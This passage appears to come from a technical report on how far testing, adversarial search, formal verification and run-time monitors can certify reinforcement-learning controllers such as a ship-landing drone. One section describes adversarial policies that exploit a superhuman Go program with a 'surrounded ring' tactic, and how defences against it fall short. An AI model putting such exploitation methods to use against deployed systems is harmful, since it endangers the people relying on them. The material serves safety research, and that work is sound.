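After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. The chance of completing the next ten-hour flight without a failure is 99%, which would be far too low for an airliner.

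Simulators have since made such long tests more practical. The landing drone chooses an action about 30 times a second, so 3 billion hours of flight contain about $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ actions. At the speed of Tomilin and colleagues' arm simulation (500 million steps in 13 minutes on one GPU), 1,000 GPUs would finish the drone's test in about six days. A drone with a camera above a moving deck is much harder to simulate than an arm, but even if the simulator were 100 times slower, the test would take less than two years on the same GPUs.

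A large company could therefore run a test that was infeasible in 1993, though only in a simulator. Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisited their earlier argument. They wrote that with much faster computers, the number of tests matters less and the main doubts shift to the test equipment and the "oracle", the program that decides whether each test passed. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

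### Evidence from outside the tests

One way around the test-time problem is to start from other evidence, such as the record of similar products. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a cautious method for this, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every probability distribution consistent with them, and reports the least favorable result.

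For example, an assessor might be 90% confident before any tests that the drone fails in fewer than one in 100,000 landings, and want to claim a rate below one in 1,000. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above one in 1,000. After 1,000 clean landings, confidence in the claim is at least

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.99999^{1000}}{0.9 \times 0.99999^{1000} + 0.1 \times 0.999^{1000}} = 0.96.$$

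Without the prior evidence, the team would need about 3,000 landings without a failure for 95% confidence. The reduction in testing is similar at the aviation level, where an assessor who is already 90% sure that the failure rate is far below one per billion hours needs about 750 million failure-free hours instead of 3 billion.

It is hard to see what could justify such a prior belief about a neural network. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has met its reliability target in all of $n$ earlier projects, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed again with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes would give 92%, enough for the example. But someone would first need to show that each of those ten products met the target, which takes the same enormous amount of testing or service.

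Redundancy is another reply. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each is wrong once in a million votes. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the errors are independent, two of the programs will be wrong together about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

Testing cannot establish independence at the level required. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are about a thousand times more frequent than independence implies, yet a century of testing would probably show none. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent versions would have.

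Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure of one version suggests that the input is hard and that the other versions are also more likely to fail on it. This applies equally to learned policies. Three landing policies trained with different seeds would all be more likely to fail in the same gusts, and any error in the simulator would affect all three. Voting can still help, as it did for the taxi policies of Gross and colleagues, but shared failures limit the benefit.

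The requirement may also be negotiable. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that prior testing cannot show the level of safety that avionics needs, but his title suggests that it is debatable whether the software alone must reach that level. For example, a drone that climbs away after a failed approach has had a failure but not an accident. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

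These replies make moderate claims easier to support, perhaps one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 landings, but they do not make a claim of one failure in a billion hours credible for a learned controller. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses that conclude accidents are improbable enough are often wrong, and not because of dishonesty.

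### Searching for failures

Random tests mostly cover easy conditions. If the drone can land safely in almost any weather, using the result of each test to choose the next one is more efficient.

*Adaptive stress testing*, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem of its own. The drone's policy stays frozen, and a second algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as the gust and the sensor error at each time step. This algorithm pays a large penalty if the episode ends without a failure, and a larger one the further the drone stayed from failing. It also pays a small penalty for each disturbance, which grows as the disturbance becomes less likely. It therefore looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances $x_1, x_2, \dots$ that makes the drone fail:

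$$\max_{x_1, x_2, \dots} \sum_t \log p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to a failure}.$$

Suppose the gusts are independent and follow a normal distribution, so that $\log p(x)$ is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant, with $x$ in standard deviations. One search finds that a single gust of five standard deviations in otherwise still air flips the drone. The sum of the log-probabilities for this sequence, leaving out the constant, is −12.5. Another search finds that ten successive gusts of one standard deviation push the drone off the deck, which gives a sum of −5. The second sequence is $e^{7.5}$, or about 1,800, times as likely as the first, so the engineers should deal with it first.

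This kind of search suits multi-policy systems because it can find gusts during the approach that bring the drone to the handover at the highest permitted speed. Separate tests of the two policies might never produce that combination.

The search can also use a second learned agent that acts in the same environment, such as another vehicle or a game opponent. Or it can work without any training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses an algorithm designed to collect varied examples to search directly for situations in which a game-playing agent does badly.

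These methods all find examples of failure, but they do not show how often the controller fails. The probability of one sequence of gusts is not the failure rate, because many other sequences may also lead to failure. *Importance sampling* can estimate the rate. The team draws test conditions from a distribution $q$ that makes difficult conditions common, then corrects for this by giving each failure the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is now the distribution of conditions in real use:

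$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ causes a failure}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose severe gusts occur in one landing in 1,000, and the drone fails in 20% of those landings and never otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.0002. A team that tests 1,000 random landings has an 82% chance of seeing no failures. If the team instead puts severe gusts into half of its 1,000 tests, it will see about 100 failures, each with a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. The estimate is $100 \times 0.002/1000 = 0.0002$, with a standard error of about 10%. Random testing would need around 550,000 landings for the same precision.

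The method's accuracy depends on how well the team judges which conditions are difficult. Suppose the drone also fails in one calm landing in 1,000 because of glare on the camera. The true failure rate is then about 0.0012. There is a 61% chance that the 500 calm tests include no glare failure, in which case the estimate stays near 0.0002, with the same small standard error, although the true rate is six times higher. If one glare failure occurs, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 0.0022. Random tests don't depend on the team's judgement of what is difficult, so it makes sense to include some.

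Uesato and colleagues combined searching for failures with estimating how often they occur, using their simulated humanoid and a simulated driving task. They trained a network to predict failures from data on weaker versions of the same agent, which failed more often. They then tested the final agent mostly in conditions where the network predicted failure, and reweighted the results to correct for that selection. This let them estimate failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days. The method works if the final agent fails in roughly the same conditions as the weaker versions.

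| Method | What it gives | Can it bound the failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests | Share of failures under stated conditions | Yes, to about $3/n$ if there are none |
| Importance sampling | Reweighted failure rate | Yes, if the tests cover every important kind of failure |
| Adaptive stress testing | A likely path to failure | No |
| Trained adversary | A way to make the policy fail, and its training cost | No |
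| Search for varied examples | A collection of failures | No |

### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

The clearest evidence that a very strong policy can still be brittle comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human in normal games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without looking ahead. When KataGo used 4,096 search steps before each move, which makes it much stronger, the adversary still won 973 of 1,000 games.

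Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not react, and it still rates its position as winning long after it has lost. Human players easily see the danger and can learn to use this tactic themselves.

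KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of this attack. The original adversary then won 118 of 2,000 games against a version that played without search, and none of 400 against one that searched. A team that retested only against the original adversary would have concluded that the fault was fixed.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) trained new adversaries against the improved versions. They also built their own defence, in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table shows the new adversaries' results. KataGo already plays above human level with about 64 search steps.

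| Defended program | Type of attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick: KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Surrounded ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Surrounded ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Surrounded ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Surrounded ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

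The attacks took much less computing power than the defences. The newly trained adversary in the last row used less than 5% of what had gone into the defended program. To a human, its rings look much like the earlier ones and are just as easy to handle. The defended program had learned to deal with the particular shapes it had met, but not with rings in general.

The ring attack also beat a program that Tseng and colleagues trained using a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network does. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the same attack works on several other leading programs. Since the type of network does not explain the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions the attack creates.

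The defences have made attacks less likely to succeed when the program searches deeply, and attacks now require more training. There is no sign yet of a complete fix. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports an expert's opinion rather than a measurement: in an August 2026 livestream, the champion Ke Jie said that people can beat top programs by "playing dumb" with chaotic moves.

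Rare failures, like the humanoid's falls, barely affect an average, but an opponent can make them common. If a kind of position comes up in one self-play game in 10 million, training barely penalises a program for misplaying it every time, yet an opponent who steers towards it can make it come up in almost every game.

Wind and waves do not adapt to exploit a controller's mistakes, so an adversary's 97% win rate in Go does not predict frequent crashes for a landing drone. The drone's risk depends on how often the conditions that expose its weak spots occur naturally, which may be more often than random tests suggest. A ship that rolls with one particular rhythm could repeat the same bad deck motion for hours, and every drone with the same frozen policy would have the same weakness. Someone could also interfere deliberately, for instance by putting a misleading pattern on the deck.

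The Go experiments also show that a search can miss failures that exist. During the nine rounds, three of the adversaries did poorly against the programs they were trained to beat. Those programs looked robust until the last adversary, which trained for longer, beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier searches had got stuck. A report of an unsuccessful search therefore needs to state its method and budget. A team that retrains a policy on the failures it has found also needs to run a new search, because the old failures only test whether the policy has learned to handle those cases.

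### What more simulation cannot settle

A simulated test gives the failure rate in the simulator. Suppose a team completes 3 billion clean simulated hours, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator hides a fault that would cause one failure per 100,000 real hours. The expected failure rate is then at least

$$0.01 \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour},$$

which is 100 times the requirement, and no amount of further simulation would reduce it. Only comparison with the real machine can, and trials on aircraft and plants regularly expose such gaps. The same goes for the program that judges the tests. Chowdhury and Joshi's rule for a successful rocket landing set no limit on tilt, so a million more episodes would have counted the same leaning rockets as successes.

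The formulas above also assume independent tests. A team might run 1,000 landings but use only 20 recordings of real wind, with 50 landings for each. Landings in the same wind tend to succeed or fail together. A rule of thumb from survey statistics puts the effective number of tests at

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of tests per group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With $m = 50$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 landings are worth about 170, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1.8%.

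*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between tests can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor knows little about the dependence and makes the most cautious assumptions, a growing number of failure-free runs can eventually reduce confidence. A long series of successes may mean that failures are rare, but it may also mean that each run tends to repeat the previous result. The practical remedy is to design the tests to be independent, with newly drawn wind, deck motion and sensor noise for each landing.

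Incomplete records of a test can also lower the confidence it supports. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines driving records that show the number of failures but not their kinds. With two failures and two possible kinds, the assessor has to calculate the confidence for all three combinations and use the lowest. A simulator can log everything, so a team can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand what to record.

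Short tests can also miss failures. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that small errors can build up, so a policy that reacts sensibly at every step may still become unsafe after many steps. A drone that hovers for 20 minutes before landing needs 20-minute tests, even if its landing takes only ten seconds.

Finally, random tests and searches cover only the conditions that someone has programmed. The 1,000 trials of the F-18 controller contained no gusts, so they could not reveal a gust that would make it fail. Adaptive stress testing would not have found one either unless the engineers had first added gusts to the simulation. Choosing what to vary is part of hazard analysis, the systematic listing of what could go wrong. If nobody thinks of ice on the deck, even 3 billion simulated hours will not test whether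 the drone can land on it.

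## Mathematical verification and run-time monitors

Each simulated landing tests one combination of wind, deck motion and starting position. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, which can cover every combination within stated ranges. The proof applies to a frozen policy together with a model of the plant, which for the drone means equations for its motion and limits on how hard the wind can push it. The proof does not cover conditions that the model leaves out, such as ice on the deck.

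Neural networks are hard to verify mathematically, but a run-time monitor and the backup controller it switches to are often easier, because both can be much simpler than the policy.

### One decision or a whole flight

A single-step property concerns one decision. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. Its network scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. The property is that forward never wins, whatever the sensor error within a stated limit. If $f$ is the network, $X$ the set of possible inputs and $Y$ the set of forbidden outputs, the verifier has to show that

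$$f(x) \notin Y \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X.$$

This requires no model of how the robot moves. However, it does not predict what happens next, so the robot might turn left and hit a wall a few steps later.

A closed-loop property concerns the whole flight or drive. From every starting state $s_0$ in a set $X_0$, the system must stay out of the unsafe set $U$:

$$s_t \notin U \quad \text{for every } s_0 \text{ in } X_0 \text{ and every step } t \le T.$$

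Each action now changes the next input, so the verifier has to analyse the network and the plant together.

An exact solver checks a single-step property by treating the network as a list of constraints and searching for an input that breaks the property. It either finds one, which engineers can examine, or proves that none exists. The problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of nonlinear units.

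Bound propagation is faster. It passes a range of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and calculates a range that must contain every output. This range is usually wider than the true one. If it is too wide to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the inputs into smaller ranges and checks each one.

### Reachability on one axis

Reachability analysis applies the same idea to closed-loop properties by calculating, step by step, where the system could be. Suppose $x$ is the drone's sideways distance from the centre of the pad in metres, and the policy corrects half of it at each step. A gust $w$ adds up to 0.1 m in either direction:

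$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad u_t = -0.5\,x_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.1.$$

The drone starts within 1 m of the centre of the deck, and the edge is 2 m from the centre. The drone is within $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$ m of the centre after one step, 0.4 m after two and 0.3 m after three, so it always stays at least 1 m from the edge.

The verifier has only the network's parameters, not the formula $-0.5x$. The simplest method bounds the position and the action separately. Positions from −1 to 1 give actions from −0.5 to 0.5, so the next position could be as far out as $1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6$ m. This bound includes impossible cases, such as a drone to the right of the pad moving further right. The error compounds at the next step, where the limit becomes $1.5 \times 1.6 + 0.1 = 2.5$ m. This is past the edge, so the verifier cannot certify the controller, although it is safe.

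A better method tracks how the action depends on the position. Suppose it can prove that the network's output is always within 0.05 of $-0.5x$. A maximum distance of $r$ then becomes $0.5r + 0.15$ at the next step.

| Step | True maximum distance | Position and action bounded separately | Link kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 | 0.60 m | 1.60 m | 0.65 m |
| 2 | 0.40 m | 2.50 m | 0.48 m |
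| 3 | 0.30 m | 3.85 m | 0.39 m |

The better method also overestimates, and its error grows from 0.05 m to 0.09 m over the three steps, but the proof still succeeds. After one step the drone is within 0.65 m, inside the starting range of 1 m. The same calculation therefore applies to every later step, so the drone stays within 1 m indefinitely.

Splitting the starting range also helps. If the verifier cuts it into four equal pieces, even the simple method gives 0.85 m after one step instead of 1.6 m. But a drone that moves freely in three dimensions has 12 state variables, and cutting the range of each into four would make about 17 million boxes. Boxes also fit badly in several dimensions, because the set of reachable states is rarely box-shaped and each new box has to enclose a distorted copy of the last one. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino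 and colleagues, 2026) describes how this "wrapping effect" made the errors of early tools compound rapidly.

### Certificates

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. With it, a condition on a single step implies a property of the drone's whole future, so we don't need to follow the drone through time.

A *Lyapunov function* must decrease at every step until the system is close to its target. In the example, the distance $|x|$ works because its next value is at most $0.5|x| + 0.1$, which is smaller than $|x|$ whenever the drone is more than 0.2 m from the centre. A *barrier function* is negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, and no step may change it from negative to positive. Here $|x| - 2$ works because even a drone at the edge is within $0.5 \times 2 + 0.1 = 1.1$ m of the centre after the next step.

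Researchers usually cannot write a certificate function by hand for a neural policy that controls a real plant, so they often train a second network to serve as the certificate. Manganaris and colleagues warn that training alone does not ensure that this network meets the certificate's conditions everywhere, so a verifier must also check it.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

A July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues sorts the methods by how many steps they cover and how strong a guarantee they give.

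| Method | Scope | Guarantee | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | One step | Proof or counterexample | Time can grow exponentially with network size |
| Bound propagation | One step | Proof, or no answer | Loose bounds |
| Mapping of unsafe inputs | One step | Exact or approximate map | Cost grows with network depth and number of inputs |
| Closed-loop reachability | Many steps | Proof within the plant model, or no answer | Errors grow with the number of steps |
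| Lyapunov or barrier certificate | Unlimited time | Proof within the plant model | Someone must find and check the function |
| Probabilistic methods | One or many steps | Bound on a probability, at a stated confidence | Some unsafe cases may remain |

Single-step verification tools are the most mature. Marzari and colleagues compared them on small, fully connected networks for aircraft collision avoidance, pole balancing and lunar landing, and the bound-propagation tools scaled best as the number of properties grew. Mapping all the unsafe inputs is harder. For one collision-avoidance network, the exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method took 12.8 seconds but found only 91% of the unsafe region. The approximate result is useful for debugging, but a safety argument must also cover the remaining 9%.

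Closed-loop proofs remain limited to small systems. According to Manganaris and colleagues, set-based reachability has succeeded mostly on simulated point masses, quadrotors and simplified cars, and many tools work only with shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds every state from which the controller can keep the system safe whatever the wind does. Solving this on a grid with 100 points per variable requires $10^{12}$ points for six variables and $10^{24}$ for twelve.

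Marzari and colleagues regard the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification as an open problem. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report on a competition for closed-loop tools, but they caution that the agreed set of problems may suit some tools better than others.

The landing drone of Angelis and colleagues is well beyond these limits because it steers by feature points in camera images. A closed-loop proof would need a mathematical model of the camera's output from every position above a moving deck. Policies with an internal memory, such as the recurrent ship-deck controller of Shankar and colleagues, are also hard to verify because their next action depends on everything they have observed so far. Marzari and colleagues note that existing methods either include memory states that could not occur in a real flight or scale poorly.

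### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, engineers could forbid the action that led into the unsafe set, but the mistake may have happened much earlier. A car that closes on an obstacle at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ m to stop. At 8 m it has not hit the obstacle yet, but no action can prevent a collision.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a method that works backwards from a failure. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. The program runs a reachability analysis until it finds a set of states that can reach the unsafe set. It then looks for other actions that would prevent this and, if there are none, goes back one step and searches again. Different failures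 may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one set of changes that fixes all the failures. The program then verifies the changed controller.

The researchers trained five cruise controllers with different seeds, and none was safe enough to certify at first. The method repaired all five, with safety proofs that hold for unlimited time. Given only the rule that collisions were forbidden, it changed the action in about 13% of the cells and took 19 seconds on average. The average score rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Further training with a rival method lowered the score sharply in some runs, and none of the resulting controllers avoided every collision, even in ordinary tests.

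Another advantage of repair over retraining is that the controller behaves exactly as before outside the changed cells, so an earlier test flight that never entered those cells would go the same way again.

A second experiment directly compares proof with testing. A controller for a simulated car completed 1,000 random drives without a violation, which by the calculation for clean records supports a failure rate below 0.3%. The verifier nevertheless found a possible violation after three steps. The repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells, some of them in regions that the test drives rarely visited. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the original controller had a rare fault there or the verifier's overestimates caused a false alarm, but only the repaired controller has a proof.

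All their examples have few state variables. The cruise-control proofs allowed for up to 200 control steps before the set of reachable states stopped growing. The landing drone makes 30 decisions a second, so 200 steps would cover less than 7 seconds of its flight.

### Keeping a certificate after the plant changes

A change in one place may invalidate a proof about a chain of policies. In *VeRecycle*, Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) studied a simulated robot that crosses a nine-room warehouse with slippery floors. A separate PPO-trained policy handles each move between rooms, and each policy has a certificate that it reaches the next room safely with probability at least $\rho$.

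The certificate is a function $C$ that is never negative and meets three conditions:

- In every starting state, $C$ is at most 1.
- In every unsafe state, $C$ is at least $1/(1-\rho)$.
- Until the robot reaches its target, the expected value of $C$ falls at every step, except where $C$ is already at least $1/(1-\rho)$.

A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and falls on average has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the quantity is at least 10 in every unsafe state, so the robot enters an unsafe state with probability at most 0.1.

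Now suppose that someone spills water in one room and nobody knows how the robot will move there. The same argument limits the chance that the robot enters that room at all. If $c$ is the lowest value of $C$ anywhere in the room, and $c$ is at least 1, the guarantee becomes

$$\rho' = \min\left(\rho,\; 1 - \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

For one policy whose path did not cross the wet room, the guarantee fell from 0.88 to 0.70. The robot's current route did cross the room, and its guarantee fell to zero. The program then multiplied the new guarantees along the other routes and found a route through four policies with a combined guarantee of at least 0.33. Nobody had to retrain a network or model the spill.

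The calculation took about a thousandth of the computing time of a new certification. Across all the changes the researchers tried, the average guarantee for a whole route was 0.38, compared with 0.42 when they trained the old certificates further and 0.20 when they started from scratch. The method did worst when the changed room was next to the goal, because the certificates there had low values over too wide an area.

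A 33% guarantee is far too low for an aircraft, and Lutz and colleagues assume that someone knows where the change is. But these certificates give a success probability that holds from every permitted starting state, which contracts between policies require and random tests cannot provide.

### How proofs bear on the three weaknesses

A proof covers one set of frozen parameters, so variation between training runs does not affect it. A policy from another run needs its own proof, and so does the same policy after retraining. Proofs also avoid the winner's curse, because a policy cannot pass a correct proof by luck. A team can therefore try to verify 200 policies and keep one that succeeds, although it could still choose one that passes only because of an error in the plant model.

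Hyperparameters affect verification only indirectly, through the size and type of the network, which can determine whether a verifier finishes. If the only settings that train well produce a network that no tool can verify, the team has to choose between a network that performs well and one it can verify.

Proofs are strongest against brittleness, because they cover every state and disturbance in the stated ranges, however rare. They give no protection outside those ranges. In the one-dimensional example, the drone stays within 1 m if gusts move it by at most 0.1 m per step. If real gusts reach 0.6 m, a drone at 1 m can end up at $0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$ m, even though the proof is still correct for the smaller gusts it covers.

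### How a run-time monitor works

While the policy operates, a run-time monitor predicts where each action would lead and compares the prediction with a threshold. If the prediction crosses the threshold, a backup controller takes over, and the policy gets control back once the danger has passed. Engineers often call this a Simplex architecture.

The monitor's threshold must leave the backup enough room to stop the descent. Suppose the drone must stay above 5 m until its landing policy takes over, and the backup can slow the descent at 2 m/s². From a descent speed of 2 m/s, the drone needs $2^2/(2 \times 2) = 1$ m to stop. A delay of 0.2 seconds before the backup acts adds 0.4 m, and allowing for an altimeter error of 0.3 m adds another 0.3 m. The monitor therefore has to intervene at 6.7 m. It should return control at a higher altitude, perhaps 7.5 m, because otherwise the two controllers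 could alternate rapidly around the threshold.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, proved a property of such a backup. Their policies balance simulated plants and also choose how long to wait before the next command. The monitor predicts the tilt $q$ after a wait of $\tau$ seconds from its current rate of change $\dot q$ and its acceleration $\ddot q$:

$$\hat q = q + \tau \dot q + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2 \ddot q.$$

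If the predicted tilt exceeds a threshold, a conventional controller replaces the policy's command and uses the shortest permitted wait. This backup is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which corrects each error in proportion to its size. The threshold is below the angle at which the backup would reach the motors' limit.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function $V(x) = x^\top P x$. If the matrix $M$ turns the state at one backup command into the state at the next, $V$ never rises under the backup as long as

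$$P - M^\top P M$$

has no negative eigenvalues. Haroon and colleagues found that this holds for a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. It fails for their 3D quadrotor with 12 state variables. There the backup updates its command every 0.04 seconds, but the model becomes unstable at intervals above about 0.037 seconds.

Even when the condition holds, the proof applies only to a linear approximation of the plant near its balance point, and only if the motors have not reached their limits. One component of the state, such as the tilt, can also grow for a while when $V$ is falling.

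On the 3D quadrotor, the learned policy did well in all the tests and never triggered the monitor, so the good results came from the policy, not a proven backup. The backup might have made the results worse. When the same type of controller flew the quadrotor alone at that update rate, a measure of its rotation was 38 times higher than with the learned policy.

A rise in the monitor's intervention rate during service can be a sign that the plant no longer matches the training conditions. The monitor overrode 0.04% of the policy's actions when the cart and pole had their normal mass, and 14% when they had 70% of that mass. Every episode still ended safely.

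### Safe driving on the wrong route

A monitor protects only against the dangers it checks for. In a multi-policy system, every movement can be safe while the higher-level decisions are wrong. A drone might fly safely towards the wrong ship, or start its approach with too little battery left for a second attempt.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested run-time monitors in a driving simulator. A planner issued faulty commands that skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted area or used too much of the fuel budget. Without a monitor, the car completed 44% of 108 missions. A Simplex monitor for collisions and road position detected none of these faults, and the completion rate stayed at 44%. A monitor that also predicted missed checkpoints, entry into restricted areas and fuel use raised the rate to 73%.

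A smaller version of the test used a trained DQN policy instead of the planner. The policy completed 28% of 36 missions without a monitor, 25% with the low-level monitor and 75% with the mission-level monitor. A comparable monitor for a landing drone would check before each handover that the next policy can start from the current state and that enough battery remains to finish or abort.

With the better monitor, just over half of the missions succeeded when it looked one or two steps ahead, and 72% succeeded when it looked four steps ahead. With the four-step horizon, it also rejected 8% of acceptable commands in drives without faults.

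The fallback controller had taken over at some point in all 30 missions that still failed. Detection usually worked, but slowing down and keeping to the lane were not enough in dense traffic or when a checkpoint was hard to reach. Tsai and Hariri injected the faults deliberately, so their success rates do not predict how often a real planner would fail.

### Whether a monitor makes the policy's reliability irrelevant

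Haroon and colleagues write that "the role of RL is not to guarantee safety" but to perform well within the limits the monitor sets. On this view, seeds, settings and brittleness affect only how well the drone flies. The team can retrain the policy every week without repeating the safety proof, because the proof covers the monitor and the backup. This is the best argument for monitors, and it largely holds when the plant is simple and a safe backup always exists.

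A short calculation shows how much it demands. If the policy heads for danger in a share $d$ of landings, and the monitor and backup fail to prevent an accident in a share $m$ of those cases, then

$$P(\text{accident}) = d \times m.$$

With $d = 1/1{,}000$ and $m = 1/100$, one landing in 100,000 ends in an accident. If a retrained policy has $d = 1/10$, the rate rises to one in 1,000 with the same monitor. The policy's reliability is irrelevant only if $m is low enough for the worst possible policy, which heads for danger on every landing. To support $m$ below one in 100,000 by tests alone, the team would need about 300,000 successful rescues. These rescues must also start from situations in which the policy actually fails, since a gust that makes the policy fail may also be difficult for the backup to handle.

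Sometimes there is no safe backup to switch to. A car can often stop at the side of the road, but a drone half a second from touching a rising deck may be unable to land well or climb away. A monitor can avoid such states by intervening earlier, but it will then abort more landings that would have gone well.

A cautious monitor can reject most of a learned controller's actions, as an experiment with a real drone shows. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, flew a small quadrotor through a narrowing artificial canyon. The monitor accepted a learned action only if every state it could lead to was clear of the walls and the drone could return from there to its current position. When the monitor assumed the worst possible air disturbance, it accepted only 25% of the learned controller's actions in the canyon, and an LQR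 backup controller flew the drone most of the time. When it estimated the disturbance from recent measurements, it accepted 63%.

The second version is more useful but has a weaker guarantee. It sets the disturbance limits at three standard deviations above and below the recent average. Even if disturbances follow a normal distribution exactly, about one in 370 falls outside these limits. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say that the method does not cover a person suddenly pushing the drone.

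The canyon experiment also relied on an external motion-capture system for the drone's position. A ship at sea has no such system, so the monitor would have to use the drone's own sensors. If the monitor and the policy share a camera, glare can corrupt the input to both. A monitor can also miss a danger that affects a quantity it doesn't measure. In tests by Haroon and colleagues, disturbances to the 3D quadrotor's thrust never triggered the monitor, partly because thrust affects height and the monitor measured tilt.

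Frequent intervention also has drawbacks. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, added a monitor to a PPO policy for the throttle of a simulated F-16. Under severe disturbances, the aircraft held the required speed at the end of 19 out of 20 runs, compared with 12 out of 20 without the monitor. But in normal conditions, the monitor increased the time the aircraft took to settle at a new speed from 2.3 to 6.3 seconds. With so few runs, 19 successes out of 20 show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is at least about 78%.

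Each unnecessary abort uses up some of a landing drone's battery. If the monitor wrongly aborts 20% of approaches and the battery allows three attempts, the drone runs out of attempts on $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of flights. The share is higher if the same wind triggers the monitor every time.

Finally, some harms have no threshold that a monitor could check. In the cancer trials that Yuan simulated, a monitor could not forbid doses above the safe limit, because nobody knows the limit until the trial is over. It could forbid large jumps in dose, or it could stop the trial after several severe side effects, but by then some patients would already have been harmed. The number of patients who receive too high a dose therefore still depends on the policy and its training seed.

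## Trials on real aircraft and plants

More simulation cannot correct an error in the simulator, so engineers eventually have to fly the aircraft or run the plant. A real trial tests the policy together with its sensors, its software connections and the model it learned from. Trials are expensive, so few are run, and a pilot or a conventional controller can usually take over. A good result may therefore be due to the policy, the safeguards or the choice of conditions.

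### Learned agents in a modified F-16

The best-known trials use the US Air Force Test Pilot School's X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that experimental software can fly. The programme grew out of a tournament of simulated dogfights that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held in August 2020. One agent, described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), switched among policies that specialised in different aspects of a fight. It came second and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

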